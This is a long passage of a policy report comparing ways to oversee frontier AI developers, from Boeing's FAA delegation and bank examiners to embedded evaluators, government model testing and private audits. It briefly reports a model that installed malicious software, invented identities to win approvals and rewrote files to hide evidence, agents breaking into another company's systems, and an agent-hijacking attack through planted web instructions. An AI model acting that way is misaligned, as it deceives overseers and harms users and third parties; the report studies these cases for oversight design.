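Delegation itself may not be a mistake. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that the FAA should keep it. American aviation had an excellent safety record under the system, and an FAA engineer working from the same incomplete documents would probably have missed the same danger.

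The case suggests what delegation needs to work. The FAA needed enough technical expertise to ask how MCAS interacted with the sensors and the pilots, not only whether each document was in order. Delegates needed to be able to report problems to the agency without risking their careers. Above all, the FAA needed to hear about design changes, because its staff had based their view of MCAS on a version that Boeing no longer planned to build. One case can't prove that any of these would have prevented the crashes, but without them the FAA had little chance of catching the problem.

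### What Congress changed, and what it left alone

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation and addressed each of these weaknesses. The FAA now approves each new delegate at the large manufacturers and assigns advisers whom delegates can contact directly. Supervisors who interfere with a delegate's work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and any later changes to it. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.

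But Boeing still employs the delegates. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegation unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. It found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that an employee outside the delegation unit had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX that the delegate thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The alleged pressure came about three years after Congress outlawed interference with delegates. Unlike in the case of the 2012 simulator result, the delegate resisted and the FAA found out.

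The FAA has been returning authority to Boeing in steps. It had stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years, and from the end of September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for these aircraft in alternate weeks. An AI regulator could likewise delegate a narrow task, keep doing the same task itself, and compare the results before delegating more.

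### Government inspectors on site

The NRC takes the opposite approach by basing government employees, called resident inspectors, at nuclear plants. It began doing this in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Operators must give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Inspectors walk through the plant, watch tests and read the operator's reports of faults. They may not own shares in the companies they inspect, and the NRC generally limits them to seven years at one site.

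Inspectors who work on site can still fail to understand what they see. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that NRC staff had seen symptoms of the leak, including rust and acid deposits, without recognising how serious they were. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection largely to spare its owner the cost. Agency managers made that decision, rather than resident inspectors who had grown too friendly with plant staff.

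The Federal Reserve assigns standing teams of examiners to the largest banks. They follow a bank all year, meet its executives and read its internal risk reports. The best evidence that such attention helps comes from Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more supervision than similar-sized banks that rank lower in their own districts. The economists found that the banks with more supervision held safer loans and had more stable earnings, but did not grow more slowly. Because they measured only the amount of supervision, their results do not show that examiners have to work inside the bank.

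Examiners can also come to identify with the bank they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that examiners were often too deferential to banks, partly because they depended on bank staff for information. An evaluator inside an AI company would similarly depend on its engineers for information.

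Rotating inspectors is the usual remedy, but it can lose knowledge they have built up. The Federal Reserve's inspector general looked into why the New York Fed had not examined the JPMorgan Chase office that lost about $6 billion in the "London Whale" trades of 2012. Examiners had identified the office as a risk and planned to look at it. But when the New York Fed reorganised its teams in 2011, the people who left took much of the teams' knowledge of the office with them. At an AI developer, whose methods may change within months, a new inspector could spend much of a short posting learning how the systems work.

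ARI would have the government supervise AI developers as it supervises banks. Federal evaluation teams would test models, while a separate oversight team, based on the Federal Reserve's bank teams, would continuously examine each developer's safety practices. ARI wants both because evaluators can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and examiners can find that the developer never ran a test it had promised. The blueprint offers no evidence of how well the bank teams have worked.

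Staffing such teams looks feasible but expensive. Ten examiners at each of six developers would total 60 people, which is more than the EU AI Office has for AI safety and ten times as many as METR has placed at Anthropic. The examiners would also need the technical depth that the NRC lacked at Davis-Besse, and the companies they inspect pay far more than a government does.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

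In September 2026, developers offered a private version of resident inspection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists their tasks as checking whether a company follows its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By the end of the month, both companies had also signed the White House accord, which commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

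Evaluators inside the company are a useful addition to outside tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. An evaluator who can see how the company trained and monitored the model has more evidence than the model's test answers alone.

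Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and said it would pay for the work directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against choosing firms that do other significant business with the developer. Anthropic accepted that the funding was a problem and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

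METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can ask for redactions only in set categories, such as customer data and legally privileged information, and METR can tell readers what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agrees with the removal. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators at this level may not own shares in the company or take its money.

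Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared evaluators in the top tier to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks.

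METR is comparable to a bank examiner in its access but not in its authority. The examiner's agency can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish and persuade. But that authority is wasted if the agency doesn't use it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. He is right about coverage, but small teams can still find a lot when the task is narrow. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A two-person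 team got similar results at OpenAI in October. By early November METR had also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had not yet published an account of the embedded team's work.

Access to design changes is harder to judge. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, but Punto Informatico lists model architecture among the things they may not share. Anthropic has reason to keep this secret, since a leak could help competitors. But an architectural change can affect safety, for instance if a new model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. A rule could let Anthropic keep the design secret while requiring it to tell METR whenever a change might weaken an existing safety test or monitor.

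### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, on much narrower terms, which the blogger thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

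These projects are useful, and they give the evaluators considerable access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them. But thezvi argues convincingly that this falls short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of the four firms is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. To use the Boeing comparison, each team inspects one part of the aircraft for a few weeks and may never hear about a redesign elsewhere.

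OpenAI also has more say over who talks to whom. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the outside team and chooses which staff they can speak to. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which limits how much the company can hide. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

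Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, OpenAI has the problem that Boeing's survey revealed, and better access to documents won't solve it, because evaluators often learn which documents to ask for from employees who are willing to mention them.

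The investigation of the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, also shows why inspectors need enough time. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one researcher described as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

### Safety officers and internal auditors

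Frontier developers have no real equivalent of Boeing's delegates, since no regulator has authorized their employees to approve a model. ARI's proposal to make an officer responsible for each safety framework comes closer. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) goes further and suggests that safety officers who sign off on required evaluations could need a licence from an industry body under government supervision. The officers from all the developers would form a standing committee with direct access to that body's board.

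A licence gives a safety officer something to lose by signing a false statement. It also gives them some independence from their employer, because they can take the credential to another company. If a manager wants a signature before a release, the officer can answer that signing could end their career. But with only a handful of developers to hire them, a dismissed officer might have few places to go. The direct line would also be safer with a rule like the aviation act's ban on interference. Boeing's experience suggests that the rule should cover pay and layoffs as well as direct orders, and that someone outside the company should review officers' careers after they refuse to sign.

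Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board instead of the managers who run the work. They are standard at banks and listed companies. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) prefer an arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the AI company leads the work and brings in outside specialists, with tiered access to the most sensitive information.

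They divide the work by what the auditors examine. Audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of danger, but their findings go out of date quickly as models and attack methods change. Audits of surrounding systems, such as the security of model weights and the monitoring of use, stay valid for longer. Findings about governance, such as who can delay a release and whether warnings reach the board, last longest and cost least. If Boeing's board had had governance auditors, they could have asked why so many delegates were afraid to report pressure without needing to understand MCAS.

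In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice now encourages this by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it doesn't specify who does the checking.

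An internal auditor could see more than METR does at Anthropic, including a planned architecture change, and could stay for years. But the auditor's findings go to a board that answers to the company's investors, and the board may not want to challenge management if the founder dominates the company. A lead agency could make the audits more useful by requiring the chief audit executive to send it any serious finding that the board has left unresolved for, say, 30 days. It could also require the company to tell it when that executive leaves and why.

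## Government testing that advises but does not approve

Government testers mostly study the model a company wants to release, whereas inspectors inside the company study how the company works. CAISI and UK AISI both test models but cannot block a release. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it.

### From the access agreement to the published result

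Each evaluation starts with an agreement, because neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five as all the major American developers, though they did not include Meta. According to NIST, the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings.

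The testers then choose which dangers to look for. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. UK AISI also studies how well safeguards hold and whether a model does harmful things that nobody asked for. Testers often want a version of the model without safeguards, to see what it can do, as well as the release version, to see whether the safeguards would stop the model from doing it.

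Classified knowledge helps government testers write the questions and judge the answers. A developer's biologists can check whether a model explains a published laboratory method correctly, but they probably don't know which unpublished details delayed past weapons programmes, and officials can't simply tell them. CAISI consults people who do know through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government.

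A developer can benefit from this knowledge without seeing the secrets. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology was becoming dangerous. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates questions about weapons from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. The company reported that in a trial on a few hundred artificial questions, the filter caught about 95 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The filter would have more difficulty catching people who hide their purpose.

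After the tests, the institute sends its findings to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards and let the institute test them again. The public often hears nothing about these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations that UK AISI had published by January 2026.

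UK AISI has instead published trends across the models it has tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes one from December 2025. The time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. Readers can learn from this that safeguards are improving, but not which developer's are weak.

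### What the testers found in ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented recent case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the version that OpenAI released in July 2025.

CAISI's team found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other layers of protection made the flaws impossible to exploit. The testers got past these protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI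 fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

UK AISI tested the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without the usual refusals, and access to the safety monitor's reasoning. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, training its filters further and changing how it enforced its usage rules.

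This case is good evidence that advice can work without a veto, at least when the fix is quick. OpenAI had a strong reason to spend a day preventing an embarrassing breach. The case is much weaker evidence that advice would work when acting on a finding would delay a launch by months. The account also comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to publicise any recommendation it rejected.

Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that in a 2026 test, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically told it to do any of this, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour. A developer probably can't patch such behaviour in a day, since it may come from the model's training rather than from a flaw in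 one piece of software.

Government testers can also compare developers. OpenAI can't run its tests on Google's unreleased models, but CAISI has agreements that let it test both companies' models. These comparisons would be more useful if governments agreed on methods. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between the British and American tests.

Both institutes warn against reading too much into their results. In their December 2024 joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. UK AISI also said in a 2024 account of its approach to evaluations that it does not declare any system safe.

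### OpenAI's plan for compulsory tests

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would make testing compulsory but leave the release decision with the developer. Congress would first establish CAISI permanently and give it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

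CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. It could recommend changes but not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI also wants the statute to set a deadline. If CAISI missed it because of a shortage of staff or hardware, or for a similar reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

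The duty to publish would improve on the current agreements. Suppose CAISI finds that a model helps amateurs break into hospital networks and recommends limiting who can use the model. Today the developer can ignore that advice without telling anyone. Under OpenAI's plan, it would have to defend its decision to customers and journalists, and perhaps later to a jury.

But the most serious findings may be the hardest to publish, because a description of how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one. OpenAI does not explain who would decide what to withhold. Khan sees a similar gap in the blueprint's rules for developers' transparency reports, and suggests filing an unredacted version with a regulator. That would also work for the government's test findings, with CAISI rather than the developer writing the public summary.

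Khan's main objection is that the plan gives the government no power to block a model. In her view, it amounts to a well-funded government team that tests models by attacking them and a rule that developers disclose the results. She thinks this could work for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo the harm.

### When the tests run late

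The deadline could matter as much as the lack of a veto, because it lets developers release untested models when CAISI is busiest.

Suppose developers submit 30 covered models a year and each evaluation takes one team four weeks. Each team can do 13 evaluations a year, so three teams can do 39 and would be busy 77 per cent of the time on average. Even with that spare capacity, a team would have to start within two days of receiving each model to meet a 30-day limit, because the evaluation takes 28 days.

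Now suppose all three teams are free and five models arrive on the same Monday. The teams finish testing three on day 28, then start on the other two and finish on day 56. Under OpenAI's rule, the developers of those two models could release them on day 30, after two days of testing.

Milder bunching also causes delays. If the 30 models arrived at random through the year, and the teams tested them in order and finished every test, about 55 per cent would miss the 30-day limit, according to a standard queueing calculation. The table gives results for some alternatives.

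| Teams | Limit | Share of models that miss the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 30 days | About 55% |
| Four | 30 days | About 21% |
| Three | 60 days | About 12% |

Real releases may cluster more than randomly timed ones, because developers compete for attention. For instance, on 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

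In this example, adding a fourth team would help, but a longer limit helps more. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline, instead of automatic permission. American merger law is similar. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the companies must supply it and then usually wait another 30 days. After that, the government needs a court order to stop the merger, so officials can't delay it forever by doing nothing.

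The 30-day period should also start only when the testers have a working model and the documents they need. Otherwise a developer could deliver a model that crashes, spend two weeks repairing it and still release it on day 30. CAISI could save time by testing minor updates less thoroughly, but it would have to judge which updates are minor before testing them.

Deadlines can affect even tests that finish on time. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that medicines the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely than others to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study in 2012. Unlike FDA reviewers, a CAISI team does not have to decide whether to approve a product, and it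 might drop its slowest tests to meet a deadline. Its report should therefore list any planned tests that it did not finish.

### What the executive order does

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps testing voluntary. President Trump signed it in June, on the day OpenAI published its blueprint. The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

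A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. The government's 30 days of access come before this limited release, which may come well before the public release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days.

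*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finished the voluntary framework by early August. The order covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model whose only danger was that it could help design a pathogen. It also doesn't mention CAISI, though the Commerce Secretary takes part through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

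Under the order, the NSA can assess a model and label it as covered whether or not its developer takes part, and may not tell the developer the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Lawyers writing for Mondaq expected participation to become nearly compulsory, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and more scrutiny from security officials. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, which Americans for Responsible Innovation calls a de facto licensing scheme, give developers another reason to cooperate.

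The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. A company with large government contracts will probably take part, but one that gives away its model weights and sells little to the government has much less reason to.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have the necessary security clearances and don't depend on developers' money. This would take extra time, but the centres could check the tests without making them public.

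### Anthropic's version with a possible stop

Anthropic (2026) published its own federal proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, eight days after OpenAI's. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

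Within six months of the law passing, each developer would have to engage a qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, then publish a review of that report. Anthropic hopes a government agency could eventually do this work too, and perhaps replace the private evaluators.

Anthropic also wants some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but offers legislators a range of options rather than one design. In one option, the agency could act only if it established one of four things:

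- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer had corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Legislators could require the agency to go to court for any of these measures. For imminent dangers, they could let it issue temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

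This makes political abuse harder, because officials could not block a model solely on their own judgment that it was dangerous. But a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no grounds to act. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. Letting CAISI's own findings count as evidence of a catastrophic risk would be a more direct safeguard.

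| Arrangement | Is testing compulsory? | Main dangers tested | Can officials stop a release? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | No | What CAISI or the developer chooses to publish |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Cyberattacks | The order gives no such power | Little, since the tests are secret |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | No | CAISI's findings and the developer's response |
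| Anthropic's proposal | Yes, at first by outside evaluators | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | In some options, on listed grounds | Developers' reports and evaluators' reviews |

### Should the tester have a veto?

The case for a veto is strongest when harm would be irreversible. A developer that discovers a privacy fault after release can fix it and compensate people, but it can't recall a pathogen or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

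American drug law shows what the power to block a product can achieve. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey thought the safety evidence was too weak. She kept sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. Congress ended automatic approval the same year. Under OpenAI's rules, Kelsey could have published her doubts, but the company could still have sold the drug.

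One reply is that a developer with government approval is no longer fully responsible for what it releases. How far that is true depends on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits against its maker. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a medicine whose warning label the FDA had approved. The device law contained a clause that overrode state requirements, and the drug law had no equivalent for prescription medicines. Congress could therefore give CAISI a veto and still keep developers liable. OpenAI and Anthropic oppose giving developers blanket immunity.

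Approval would still change how people behave. A company's safety team may find it harder to argue for another month of tests once the government has approved the model.

Developers also object to delay. The Next Web reports that before Trump signed the June order, AI companies argued that compulsory tests would slow American innovation, help Chinese rivals that faced no such rules and set a precedent for government gatekeeping. The worry about delay applies to any compulsory test, with or without a veto. In the invented example, if developers had to wait for every result, models would spend just under two weeks in the queue on average before their four weeks of testing. That delay matters when rivals release every few months, but more teams would shorten it.

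Fear of gatekeeping is harder to dismiss, because an administration could use a veto against a company it dislikes. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Khan criticizes OpenAI's plan but accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep a single government censor out of the release decision.

The available tests also limit what a veto could achieve. Kelsey could ask for animal studies and clinical data, but CAISI has no agreed way to measure loss of control. A general power to approve models would force officials to answer yes or no when the science supports neither. A narrow emergency power like the one ARI proposes would avoid much of this problem, because it would leave most findings as advice and still cover the cases where advice is least adequate.

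### Losing access to the model

Voluntary testing works only if developers keep sharing their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. An American official said the request was justified "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

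Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 that month without giving it to UK AISI. The institute's director told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

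UK AISI has some of the world's most experienced testers, but it can still lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, though developers might then launch later in Britain or not at all. AISI has not asked for such a rule, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

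### Updates, and mistaking a test for approval

A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular safeguards and tools. Suppose CAISI tests a model that can work alone for an hour, and the developer later lets it run for three days and connects it to laboratory equipment. The model is now more dangerous, even though its weights haven't changed. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but doesn't specify them. Anthropic's rule for when developers must publish new safety documents would be a reasonable start. It applies when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards than a similar earlier model. A retesting rule should also apply when a model gets new tools or works unsupervised for longer.

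Tests before public release can also come too late. UK AISI warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building their models, and a company may use a model internally for months before launching it. OpenAI accepts that tests tied to releases may not show governments enough, and proposes periodic outside assessments that would also cover internal use.

Buyers may treat any government test as a seal of approval, whatever caveats the testers attach. OpenAI's plan could encourage this, because it would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A model with alarming results could still qualify, because the plan would require only that it be evaluated. A company could then advertise the model as eligible for government use, and few customers would check what the testers had found. To prevent this, agencies could refuse to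 buy a model until its developer had resolved the serious findings. CAISI could also publish a short notice for each evaluation, naming the exact version it tested, the dangers it did not test for, and any serious finding the developer had left unresolved.

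## Accrediting and supervising private auditors

Government testing teams are small, and a few launches in the same week can overload them. Private companies and nonprofits that audit developers' models and practices could add capacity. Some laws and proposals call these auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs). But auditors often depend on developers for income and access, and outsiders can't easily tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

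### How the arrangement works

The lead agency first accredits an auditor, officially recognising it as competent and independent enough for a particular task. Suppose a firm wants to audit developers' protections against cyberattacks. It sends the agency its staff's qualifications, its test methods and a list of its clients. The agency accredits it for cyber risks but not for biological risks, where the firm has no experts.

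The auditor then tests a developer's models, reads its internal records, interviews its staff and reports the findings. Some months later, the agency picks a few of the auditor's completed audits and repeats parts of them. If it finds a serious fault that the auditor missed, it asks for the working papers to learn whether the auditor was unlucky, careless or dishonest. It can then demand better methods or withdraw the accreditation.

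The developer stays responsible for its models throughout, and under ARI's plan the adequacy check stays with the government.

### How deep an audit should go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what auditors should see. Several contributors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate developers. Those organisations could gain work if audits became common, but these contributors also know better than most what developers hold back.

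They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company's overall safety. A public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a more capable internal model with broader permissions. The company may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still carry out the task when a program splits it into small steps. Good protections on the public product achieve little if a thief can copy the weights from a badly guarded computer.

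Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through the developer's interface; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the developer doesn't mention | $300,000–$600,000 |
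| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the inside of key systems; safety records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

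They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 in the near term for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year and level 3 in early 2027 at the earliest. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has the lasting access of a level 3 auditor, but not the authority to examine any system or decision.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is modest for a company that spends $100 million a year on training. Finding qualified people and persuading developers to open their records will probably be harder than finding the money. Because an auditor may also work for a developer's rival, Brundage and colleagues borrow a method from company mergers, where separate "clean teams" read confidential documents but stay out of decisions the information could influence. Auditors could also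 work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. In return, the developer shouldn't watch the tests or train its models on the questions. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

Findings would also expire. If the model or its safeguards changed materially, earlier conclusions would be downgraded until someone reviewed them. Areas that change slowly, such as governance, might need a thorough review once or twice a year, while automated monitoring would track settings that change daily. There is no agreement yet on how large a change counts as material, and a developer that updates its models every week would have good reason to argue for a high threshold.

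### Four designs

Proposals differ most in how much control they give developers over their own auditors.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who accredits | Who can overrule the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Developer, which must choose one | Developer, as a customer | Government | Government, by suspending or withdrawing the licence |
| Opt-in private governance (Ball) | Developer, if it takes part | Developer, as a customer | Government | Government, as the private body's overseer |
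| Three-phase shift (ARI) | Developer chooses one examiner; the second is the government or its choice | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs | Government, separately for each area of risk | Government, which alone imposes penalties |
| Evaluation clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, as the auditors' overseer |

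Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have the government set outcomes and license several competing private regulators to achieve them. For example, the government might require that a model not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a bioweapon than existing tools already do. Each private regulator would work out what its customers, the developers, must do to achieve that outcome and check that they did it. A developer in good standing with its private regulator would be in good standing with the government.

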